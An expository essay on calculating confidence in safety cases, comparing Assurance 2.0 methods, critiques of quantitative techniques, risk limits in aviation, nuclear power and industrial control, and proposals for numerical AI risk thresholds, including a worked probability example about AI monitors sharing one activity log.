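Both calculations came from Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases. They had noticed early on how quickly the results fall as an argument gains levels. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they consider a claim that rests on three subclaims and a sideclaim, each of which rests on four further claims, and so on. If the confidence in every claim at the bottom is 0.99, the product is 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, 0.53 after three and less than 0.08 after four. By the fourth level, the argument rests on 256 claims, and the sum of doubts no longer guarantees any confidence in the top claim.

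Bloomfield and Rushby observe that modern aircraft are safe, even though calculations like this would give little confidence that they are. They explain this partly by the fact that a flight control system reads its sensors many times a second, so it usually corrects a small error within a few cycles. The calculations leave this out. The low results were also a practical problem because Bloomfield and Rushby wanted to combine confidence in a system's design with its record of failure-free operation, and the statistical method for doing so needs an initial confidence above 0.9.

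A low result may be correct, since an argument that needs 256 uncertain claims to be true may deserve little confidence. Another complaint is that the results ignore the argument's structure. The confidence in the top claim is the product of the figures at the bottom, however the developer connects them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that removing a whole branch of the argument, with its evidence, raises the calculated confidence. For the same reason, as Barrett and colleagues note, a more thorough case tends to get a lower score.

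The aviation software standard DO-178C illustrates this problem. For less critical software, engineers may check the code directly against broad requirements. For more critical software, they must also write detailed requirements and check the code against those first. The argument for the more critical software contains more claims, but engineers trust it more because each step is smaller and easier to justify.

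Part of this complaint is about how people read the product. If the top claim needs a branch, deleting that branch omits the doubt from the calculation without reducing it. But the complaint is fully justified when a branch is a backup. If a developer has tested a program and then also analyzes its code, the second check should not make anyone less confident, but multiplying the two figures lowers the combined confidence.

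For some years, assessors using Assurance 2.0 could correct such results by hand. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their 2024 paper saying they no longer recommended either calculation for general use. They set out the replacements in their December 2025 report on quantifying confidence and posted a revised version in March 2026.

### Matching the calculation to the argument

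The first step in the new method is to ask why a claim has several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby represent doubt about a claim as a set of scenarios in which the claim would be false. Evidence rules out some of these scenarios, and confidence is the share ruled out. How the subclaims' shares combine depends on the kind of argument.

**Independent checks of one thing.** Suppose a developer claims that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 0.95 confidence in this, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 0.90. The two methods have different weaknesses, so doubt remains only about scenarios that neither rules out:

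Doubt in the claim = doubt after testing × doubt after analysis = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Confidence in the claim is therefore 0.995. The assumption of independence matters more when the checks are weak. Two checks at 0.49 give 0.74 under this formula, but the right figure could be anywhere from 0.49, if they rule out the same scenarios, to 0.98, if they rule out entirely different ones. An assessor who cannot show that the checks are independent can use the confidence of the stronger check alone.

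When subclaims cover separate hazards, the assessor averages the confidence in them, weighting each by its share of the risk. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one hazard alone accounts for 60 percent of the risk, a second alone for 30 percent, and everything else, including both hazards together, for 10 percent. With confidence of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 in the three subclaims, the overall confidence is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905.

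When **steps build on each other**, the assessor uses the chain rule, multiplying the confidence in each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to the response to a new cyber attack and get 0.22 again. They now call this figure exact, because revision is defined as starting from a detection, and removal as starting from the result of the revision.

The product is exact only under some readings of what the assessors meant by the figures. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget, staff and research may support all three steps. A team that detects an attack within a day is probably well run, and so more likely than average to finish the revision on time. If 0.81 is the confidence in the revision after any detection, fast or slow, the product is too low.

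For every kind of argument, the assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the sideclaim, for example that the list of hazards is complete. If that confidence is 0.99, the confidence for the hazards falls from 0.905 to 0.896.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the calculations for three subclaims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Calculation | When it applies | Confidence in the claim |
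|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must be true, dependence unknown | 0.55 |
| Product | All must be true, independent | 0.612 |
| Chain rule | Each builds on the last, with conditional figures of 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third | 0.761 |
| Plain average | Separate hazards of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | Separate hazards with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Highest figure | Checks of one thing that overlap completely | 0.9 |
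| Product of doubts | Independent checks of one thing | 0.997 |

The doubt ranges from 0.003 to 0.45, a factor of 150, because the calculations concern different probabilities. The sum of doubts, the product and the chain rule concern the probability that all three subclaims are true. The highest figure and the product of doubts concern the probability that at least one is true. An average gives the probability that one subclaim, picked at random according to the weights, is true. A developer who wants a high score has a strong incentive to describe the subclaims as independent checks, so a reviewer should examine that description as carefully as the evidence.

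The calculation for independent checks has two weaknesses, the first of which is how it treats the sideclaim that the checks are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that an assessor is 90 percent confident that testing and static analysis are independent. Multiplying 0.995 by 0.9 gives about 0.895, which is less than the 0.95 from testing alone, so adding the second check again reduces confidence. But if the checks overlap, the assessor still has 0.95 confidence from testing. A better estimate is therefore 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.99.

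The second weakness is that the formula can count the same information twice. Bloomfield and Rushby measure confidence from evidence as the probability of the claim given that evidence, which includes whatever the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose the assessor first gave the claim a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Testing alone raises the probability to 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 4.75. Analysis alone raises it to 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, a ratio of 2.25. If the results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, the two together give odds of 4 × 4.75 × 2.25, or about 43 to 1. The doubt is then 0.023, more than four times the 0.005 that the formula gives. The formula would be correct if 0.95 and 0.90 were the probabilities that testing and analysis, respectively, are conclusive, and if an inconclusive check gave no evidence either way.

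### When an average over hazards is legitimate

The weighted average is correct if exactly one of the listed situations will arise and the claim is about that one. Suppose the next emergency on an aircraft will be an engine fire with probability 0.6, a loss of cabin pressure with probability 0.3, or something else with probability 0.1. If the crew would handle these with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 respectively, the probability that they will handle the next emergency is the weighted average, 0.905. An average over operating conditions, such as day and night flights, works the same way.

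Many safety cases make the stronger top claim that every hazard is under control. This claim is false if any control is inadequate, even if the hazard it addresses never arises. If the controls for the three hazards are adequate with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, and these are independent, the probability that all three are adequate is 0.684. Whatever the dependence, this probability cannot exceed 0.80, the lowest of the three, so it cannot equal the average of 0.905.

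The error grows with the number of hazards. For twenty independent hazards at 0.95 each, the average is 0.95, but the probability of the conjunction is 0.36. An average is never lower than the smallest figure in it, so if every hazard passes a threshold, the average does too. Averaging therefore preserves conjunction closure, but like Clermont's minimum rule, it does so by overstating the probability of the conjunction. It is also more lenient than the minimum rule, because strong claims can make up for a weak one.

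Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that 0.90 is the share of the doubt about a hazard that the evidence has removed, not the probability that the hazard is under control. But then 0.905 is also a share of doubt, and the assessor has to know the initial amount of doubt to convert it into a probability for the top claim. The reply is also hard to reconcile with their definition of confidence as a probability.

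A developer can still use the average honestly to support a claim about expected harm. Suppose that each control either works completely or not at all, and that without any controls the three hazards would cause an average of ten deaths over the system's lifetime, six from the first, three from the second and one from the third. The expected number of deaths with the controls is 6 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.20, or 0.95, which is 9.5 percent of ten. This is correct even if the controls depend on each other, because expected values add. The average therefore supports the claim that the controls remove 90.5 percent of the expected harm. Whether the remaining 9.5 percent is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is and what it would cost to reduce it.

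### One weak claim among twenty

Averaging can also hide a single serious problem. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve earlier techniques. They slightly changed examples that the techniques' inventors had published and checked whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. For the other three, they had no worked example that they could reproduce and suitably vary.

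One technique gives each claim two scores, one for how sufficient the evidence is and one for how insufficient it is. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument over 21 hazards. With good evidence throughout, the claim that the developer had dealt with every identified hazard scored 0.801 for sufficiency. They then supposed that the evidence for one hazard was terrible, scoring 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency. The sufficiency score for the claim about all the hazards fell only to 0.765, and the argument was still acceptable under the technique.

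They then merged nineteen of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. The score fell to 0.079, and the argument was rejected under the technique. How many hazards an analyst lists is partly a matter of taste, so whether a system goes into service should not depend on it.

In another technique, doubt about whether the list of hazards was complete had little effect on the result. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 percent to 86 percent.

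Bloomfield and Rushby's method handles this last example well. It treats completeness as a sideclaim, so the assessor multiplies the confidence from the subclaims by the confidence that the list is complete. If these are 0.9 and 0.001, the result is 0.0009.

Their average handles a single bad claim less well. If nineteen subclaims have a confidence of 0.95 and the twentieth has 0.05, the average is 0.905. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their calculations are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, but reply that assessors calculate confidence only after deciding that the argument is sound. To decide that, assessors must judge every subclaim true and agree that the subclaims together imply the top claim. Nobody would judge a claim with a confidence of 0.05 to be true, so the assessment stops until the developer has dealt with the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby think the older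 techniques failed because they used one calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about the number of hazards. With two subclaims at 0.95 and 0.50, the plain average is 0.725. If the analyst divides the first into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 0.95, the average rises to 0.909. They call this contrived, arguing that if a developer divided one test campaign into ten, each small campaign would justify less confidence than the whole.

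That is true of evidence but not of hazards. If a broad hazard is under control, so is every part of it, so an assessor cannot be less confident about a part than about the whole. The solution is to divide the original hazard's weight among the ten parts, which keeps the average at 0.725. Graydon and Holloway noticed that the published examples that gave weights for hazards weighted them all equally, although some hazards are obviously more dangerous than others.

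Graydon and Holloway mainly concluded that nobody had shown these techniques to be trustworthy. They suggested checking whether different assessors get similar results for the same argument, whether different good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether low scores predict accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with worked examples rather than tests like these. They will also have to persuade the people who write safety cases. According to Barrett and colleagues' summary, only one of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) had a positive opinion of numerical methods, and 13 had a negative one.

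### Judging each subclaim true

Bloomfield and Rushby rely on the soundness check to catch bad subclaims, so it matters a great deal how much confidence is needed to judge a subclaim true. A confidence of 0.05 is clearly too low, but it is less clear whether 0.95 is high enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby require the justification to be "indefeasible", meaning that the assessors have considered all reasonable objections and are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They accept that this falls short of certainty. For claims that rest directly on evidence, they wrote in 2022 that the weight of the evidence must cross "some threshold". They suggested measuring this weight with quantities such as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, though assessors may also judge it informally. Barrett and colleagues write that once the evidence is weighty enough, the assessors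 proceed as if the claim were true. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that if a developer lowers the threshold and collects less evidence, a sound case remains sound, but people should be less confident in its top claim.

So the soundness check brings back a threshold for each part, along with the "quick and dirty" bookkeeping that Makinson warned about. A threshold for the strength of the evidence is no safer, because a long conjunction can be improbable even when each part has strong support.

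Bloomfield and Rushby can answer that they calculate confidence afterwards for this reason. But doing so reveals accumulated doubt only if the assessors choose the right calculation. The table shows three safety cases, each of which needs all twenty of its independent subclaims to be true. The assumption is that assessors are willing to judge a subclaim true when their confidence in it is 0.95.

| Confidence in the twenty subclaims | Soundness check | Average | Product |
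|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteen at 0.95, one at 0.05 | Fails | 0.905 | 0.02 |
| All at 0.95 | Passes | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| All at 0.9975 | Passes | 0.9975 | 0.95 |

In the second case, every subclaim is well supported, so the argument passes the soundness check. If the assessors then average their confidence in the subclaims, they report a confidence of 0.95 in a claim that is probably false.

One possible solution is to make the soundness check so strict that only nearly certain claims pass. For the argument that rests on 256 claims, guaranteeing 0.95 confidence in the top-level claim would require about 0.9998 confidence in each. Assessors probably could not tell a claim at 0.9998 from one at 0.99 by careful discussion, yet the conjunction of 256 independent claims at 0.99 has a probability of less than 0.08.

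It is more practical to use the old calculations again for the arguments that need them. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the product and the sum of doubts as supplements, since a low result can show that a case needs a closer look. But when the top claim requires every subclaim to be true, one of these or the chain rule should be the main calculation.

### Five claims with a shared assumption

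Even the right kind of calculation can go badly wrong if several claims depend on the same assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a computer that has to keep tasks from interfering with each other. One claim is that the tasks cannot take each other's processing time, and another is that they cannot use each other's memory, but the same core part of the operating system may enforce both restrictions.

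Software testing has a similar weakness, because engineers use the specification both to write the program and to decide whether its outputs are correct. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the procedure for judging outputs has a 0.95 probability of being right if the specification is correct, but only a 0.02 probability if it is not.

For complicated cases like this, they recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which claims influence which, with conditional probabilities for every link. Software can't derive the network from the safety case, because the case doesn't record these dependencies. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) notes that the extra work of numerical methods discourages practitioners from using them. It estimates the effort for three methods and finds that belief networks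 take more on average than a newer method called Certus. Other engineers are developing alternatives that keep ignorance separate from disbelief, as Clermont does. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), for example, gives each part of the argument separate figures for belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

An assessor can work out a simple case by hand. Suppose an AI developer has five monitoring programs, and all of them read the same activity log. The log is complete with a probability of 0.9. If it is complete, each monitor works with a probability of 0.98, and if it is not, each works with a probability of only 0.5. Given the state of the log, the monitors succeed or fail independently. The probability that any one monitor works is then

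0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932

Suppose first that each monitor looks for a different kind of attack, so the developer needs all five to work. An assessor who treats them as independent gets 0.932⁵, or about 0.70. The correct figure is higher:

P(all five work) = 0.9 × 0.98⁵ + 0.1 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.82

The shared log helps here for the same reason as the shared batch of steel in the bridge example.

Now suppose that all five monitors look for the same kind of attack, so the developer needs only one of them to work. The doubt in each monitor is 0.068. If they were independent, the probability that all five fail would be 0.068⁵, or about 1 in 690,000. The correct calculation is

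P(all five fail) = 0.9 × 0.02⁵ + 0.1 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.0031

This is about 1 in 320, more than 2,000 times the figure for independent monitors. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the log is incomplete.

| What the assessor wants to know | If the monitors were independent | With the shared log | Limit for any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that all five work | 0.70 | 0.82 | At least 0.66 |
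| Probability that all five fail | 1 in 690,000 | 1 in 320 | At most 1 in 15 |

The last column uses only the 0.932 for each monitor. The sum of doubts gives the first limit and the highest single figure gives the second, so an assessor can rely on both without knowing about the log. Both limits are cautious, but 1 in 15 is so far from 1 in 690,000 that the assessor should be wary of how much the smaller probability depends on independence.

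The example also shows that making the log more likely to be complete would help more than making the monitors fail less often when it is complete. Halving that failure rate for every monitor hardly changes the probability that all five fail, but that probability falls to about 1 in 3,200 if the developer instead raises the chance of a complete log from 0.9 to 0.99.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method works reasonably well if the developer lists the completeness of the log as a sideclaim. The assessor then uses 0.98 for each monitor and multiplies the result by 0.9 for the sideclaim. The probability that all five monitors work comes out at 0.81, close to the correct 0.82. The probability that at least one works comes out at 0.90, well below the correct 0.997, because multiplying by 0.9 assumes that no monitor works when the log is incomplete. This underestimate is on the safe side, but it is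 dangerous if nobody notices that the monitors share a log and the safety case presents them as five independent checks.

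## Deriving a threshold from the cost of error

An assessor who demands a confidence of 0.95 in a safety case should be able to explain why the figure isn't 0.9 or 0.999. The assessor could justify the figure by comparing the harm from approving an unsafe system with the harm from rejecting a safe one.

### From two losses to a threshold

Suppose a regulator can let a developer deploy a system or make the developer withhold it. Deploying an unsafe system causes a loss U, such as deaths and damage. Withholding a safe one causes a loss W, because people miss its benefits. If p is the probability that the system is safe, then

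Expected loss from deploying = (1 − p) × U

Expected loss from withholding = p × W

Deploying has the lower expected loss if

p / (1 − p) > U / W

The odds that the system is safe must therefore exceed the ratio of the two losses. If an unsafe system would do $999 million of harm and a safe one would bring $1 million of benefits, the odds must exceed 999 to 1, which is a probability of 0.999. Cheng derived his rule for civil trials in the same way, assuming that the two losses were equal.

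The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in a 1968 article, *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. He compared the harm of convicting an innocent defendant with the harm of acquitting a guilty one, as Günther does to get his threshold of 10/11.

The threshold applies to the claim that the system is safe, not to each subclaim, because the losses depend on whether the whole system is safe. Suppose safety requires twenty independent subclaims to be true, and each has a probability of 0.999. The probability that all twenty are true is about 0.98. The expected loss is then about $20 million from deploying the system and about $1 million from withholding it. A regulator who applied the 0.999 threshold to each subclaim would still approve the system.

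The threshold depends on whose losses the regulator or developer counts. A developer that would keep the whole $1 million but pay for only a tenth of the harm faces a ratio of about 100 to 1, and would accept a 0.99 probability that the system is safe. The threshold also depends on the alternative to deploying. If three more months of testing would settle whether the system is safe, and the delay would cost $100,000, the ratio rises to 9,990 to 1 and the threshold to 0.9999.

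Adding up losses also ignores who bears them, and the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that risk limits rely mostly on this kind of utilitarian reasoning, but regulators can build in other principles. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

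### When the safety argument may be wrong

Many safety cases claim a failure rate instead of plain safety. Such a claim may be false, and in the earlier example of a system whose tests missed the conditions of real service, this possibility accounted for nearly all of the risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the general formula. If the claim is true, the failure rate is at most the claimed rate. If it is false, the rate is at most some worst plausible rate. Therefore

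P(accident on the next use) ≤ confidence × claimed rate + doubt × worst plausible rate

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a system fails at most once in ten million uses, and thinks that otherwise it could fail as often as once in a hundred. The limit is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

This is about one in a thousand, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. The table shows what happens if the developer improves one figure at a time.

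| Claimed rate | Confidence | Worst plausible rate | Limit on accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Making the claim a thousand times stronger barely helps, while stronger evidence for the original claim or a better backup system helps a great deal. A fallback argument can also help. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 even when the main claim is false, the limit in the first row falls to about 1 in 9,000.

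If assessors are 99 percent confident in a claim of one failure in a billion, as in aviation, and the worst plausible rate is 1 in 1,000, they can show only that the risk is below about 1 in 100,000. Bishop and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which official assessments were badly wrong. They think that false safety claims are usually not very dangerously wrong, so the true risk may be far below this limit. They want companies and regulators to study how often past claims were false, and by how much, so that assessors don't have to guess these figures.

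A regulator can also use the formula to work out how much confidence to demand. Suppose each use of a system brings $100 of benefit and an accident does $10 million of harm. The benefits outweigh the expected harm if the probability of an accident per use is below 1 in 100,000. If the claimed rate is 1 in ten million and the worst plausible rate is 1 in 100, the regulator should demand a confidence of about 0.999 in the claimed rate. If a backup system reduces the worst plausible rate to 1 in 1,000, a confidence of about 0.99 is enough.

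### Trading a strong claim for a weaker one

When regulators licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England in the early 1990s, they had to judge the software of its main protection system. The software was originally required to fail at most once in every 10,000 demands, or occasions when the reactor needs protection. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review then found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands would be sufficient, partly because the reactor also had a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted the weaker claim.

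Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that people involved seemed to reason that if they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain. To find out when this is justified, they made the most pessimistic assumption, that the system always fails if the stronger claim is false. If y is the claimed failure probability and x is the doubt in the claim, then

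P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

An expert can therefore use x + y − xy as a safe figure in the calculation for the whole plant. But to support a figure of one in 1,000 with a claim of one in 10,000, the expert needs 99.91 percent confidence in that claim. An expert with 99 percent confidence cannot get a figure below one in 100, however strong the claim is.

Failure-free operation improves the figure quickly at first. Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 2,000. The safe figure is about 1 in 95 before the system has operated, and about 1 in 1,700 after 50 demands without a failure. A system that fails on one demand in ten would have only a 0.005 probability of surviving 50 demands, so the expert can nearly rule it out. Most of the remaining doubt concerns systems only somewhat worse than the claimed 1 in 2,000.

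Further operation helps less, and the figure can never fall below the original 1 in 2,000 unless the expert assigns some probability to the system having no faults. In that case, enough failure-free operation can make the expert nearly certain that there are none. Stronger claims need more operation. In an example from the 2024 paper, someone with 80 percent confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 accident-free missions to justify a limit of 1 in 10,000.

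All this assumes that the demands are typical of real service, that someone notices every failure, and that the system stays the same. The last assumption is often untrue of systems that use machine learning. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to self-driving cars that have occasional crashes, receive new software or move to new places. After a change of software or place, the assessor needs some belief about how the old and new failure rates are related.

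Operating experience alone cannot show that an accident rate is extremely low. To show with 95 percent confidence that cars cause at most one death per ten billion miles, they would have to drive about 30 billion miles without a death. Operators can begin with a few units and add more as the safety record grows, but this works only if society can withstand the first accident.

### Dividing a doubt budget

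A regulator can also fix the total doubt a safety case may contain and have the developer divide it among the subclaims. The probability that at least one subclaim is false then cannot exceed that total, however the subclaims depend on each other. If the total is 1 percent and there are twenty subclaims, an equal division allows 0.05 percent doubt for each, so each subclaim needs a confidence of 0.9995.

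| Ratio of losses | Confidence required in the whole claim | Total doubt allowed | Doubt allowed for each of twenty subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 999 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.005% |

Sideclaims also need a share of the budget. If an assessor has 0.5 percent doubt that the list of hazards is complete, only half of a 1 percent budget is left for everything else.

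Few assessors can judge such small doubts directly, so a developer may have to reach them by combining independent checks of the same subclaim.

Equal shares are simple but can waste money when some failures do more harm than others. Suppose 100 people will die if subclaim A is false, and one will die if subclaim B is false. Suppose also that reducing the doubt in either subclaim to a given level costs $1,000 divided by that doubt, so halving the doubt doubles the cost. The table compares two ways of spending $400,000.

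| Division | Doubt in A | Doubt in B | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.505 |
| Lowest expected deaths | 0.275% | 2.75% | 0.303 |

The second division prevents 40 percent of the expected deaths at no extra cost, although it raises the total doubt from 1 percent to about 3 percent. When the harms differ this much, the regulator should set the budget in expected deaths rather than in doubt.

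The cost of reducing each doubt matters too. If every false subclaim would cause the same disaster, a developer should accept less doubt in subclaims that are cheap to check and more in those that are expensive. In general, the next dollar should go wherever it removes the most expected harm. The developer has divided the budget correctly when another dollar would remove the same amount of expected harm wherever it was spent, because moving money between subclaims would then bring no gain.

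### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and industrial control

Aviation has a budget of this kind. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide in the 1970s, and the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators set a target of less than one system-caused accident per ten million hours, down from about four. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing the target equally allows each condition one accident per billion hours.

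The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, on average, for a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Its *AC 25.1309-1B* includes a section on how to calculate this average. Writers on AI sometimes misunderstand the limit, which applies to each failure condition rather than to the whole aircraft. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), for instance, presents it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and converts it to one per 114,155 plane-years. If an aircraft has 100 such failure conditions, each at the limit, the corresponding figure for all its systems is one per 1,142 years of continuous flight.

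Nuclear regulators set different limits for different events. In the UK, a member of the public's annual risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This usually means paying for further safety measures unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so operators weigh costs against benefits only within fixed limits. Critics call the principle vague and say it can discourage innovation.

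The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts from a health objective that a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of death that people nearby already face. This is hard to apply directly, so NRC staff use subsidiary goals for damage to the reactor core and for large early releases of radioactive material. Such goals don't always match the health objective, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reports significant margins between them. The NRC also considered a limit of one large release per million reactor-years, but staff found it stricter than the health objective.

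In industrial control, the international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels for functions such as closing an emergency shutdown valve. Each level specifies a range for the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions in continuous use, the ranges are rates of dangerous failure per hour.

| Field | Limit or goal | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Accidents due to all of an aircraft's systems |
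| Aviation | 1 in a billion per flight hour | One catastrophic failure condition |
| Nuclear power, UK | 1 in 10,000 per year, and 1 in a million | Death of a member of the public |
| Nuclear power, US | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Damage to the reactor core |
| Nuclear power, US | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Large early release of radioactive material |
| Industrial control, level 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 per demand | Failure of one safety function |
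| Industrial control, level 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per demand | Failure of one safety function |

These numbers are not directly comparable. A level 4 function that fails once in 10,000 demands leads to one accident in 100,000 years if a demand occurs only every ten years. The number of accidents also depends on total exposure. An airline industry that flies 50 million hours a year could meet the target of one accident per ten million hours and still have five accidents a year caused by aircraft systems. A core damage goal of one event per 10,000 reactor-years allows a country with 100 reactors one such event per century.

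Most of the limits have no required level of confidence. NRC staff acknowledged in a 1997 paper that uses of the safety goals had not included quantitative statements about confidence, and Bishop and colleagues criticized IEC 61508 for the same omission in 2011. A British study group discussed requiring operators to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but regulators had not adopted the idea by then.

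Regulators don't always use the numbers to decide individual cases. The NRC, for example, meant its safety goals as general guidance, not as a basis for specific licensing decisions. Safety in these industries also depends on design rules, inspections and layers of protection, so their good records are not evidence that a numerical limit would be enough by itself.

### Proposals for AI

In 2024, AI companies were setting capability thresholds, the levels of skill at which a model needs extra safeguards, but they did not appear to have clear limits on the probability and severity of the harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues, writing that year, call such limits risk thresholds and consider them better in principle because they concern harm directly. Risk thresholds in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company compare the risks from cyber attacks and biological weapons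 and spend its safety budget consistently. They would also make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A general-purpose model can cause harm in more ways than anyone can list, and the capabilities that make harm possible often have good uses too. A risk threshold also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Somebody must also decide how to weigh deaths against benefits, although a company that sets a capability threshold makes the same choice implicitly.

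Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They thought regulators were the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and that these thresholds could play a larger part once risk estimates improved.

Later proposals have mostly added detail to this plan. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers set a limit on probability times severity and translate it into measurable targets for a model's skills and its safeguards. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for a public process to set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, as regulators did for aircraft, and reports that no major jurisdiction has held one. Aviation regulators could start from accident records, but many uses of AI have none. Developers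 have been slow to adopt numerical thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* includes a recommendation that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

Lawmakers have so far set numerical thresholds for the severity of harm but not for its probability. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft federal law with similar figures, under which a judge could block a model's release. But every powerful model has some chance of causing $1 billion in damage, so a judge would still have to decide what probability is high enough to justify blocking the release.

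Anterola, Ball and colleagues try to connect these figures to probability in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). For each kind of cyber attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, they estimate that safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would allow to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

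These figures rest on the researchers' assumptions about attackers, and the $1 billion in California's law is for a single incident, not a year. The researchers found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. They also do not want the estimate to decide whether a company may release a model. For cyber attacks, they propose a capability threshold that triggers extra safeguards if a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Estimates of harm therefore still have only an indirect role two years after Koessler and colleagues' paper.

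In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reasons that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His figure for meltdowns is a thousand times stricter than the American goal for core damage, but his limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his figure for meltdowns. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, one in ten million for an event that kills 1,000 people would become about one in 80 trillion for one that kills eight billion.

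In February 2026, Russell said that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", as Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports. His figure compares an annual limit on nuclear risk with estimates of the total risk from AI. A 10 percent risk spread over twenty years is about 0.5 percent a year. That is a smaller gap than he described, but it is still 50,000 times a limit of one in ten million.

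No current safety argument could show that a system meets Russell's limit for extinction, which is one in 100 million per year. If the worst plausible risk is one in 100 per year, the chance that the argument is wrong must be less than one in a million. Adopting his limit would in effect ban such systems until people understood them far better. This may be the right policy, given what is at stake, but regulators should not expect developers to comply by writing longer safety cases.

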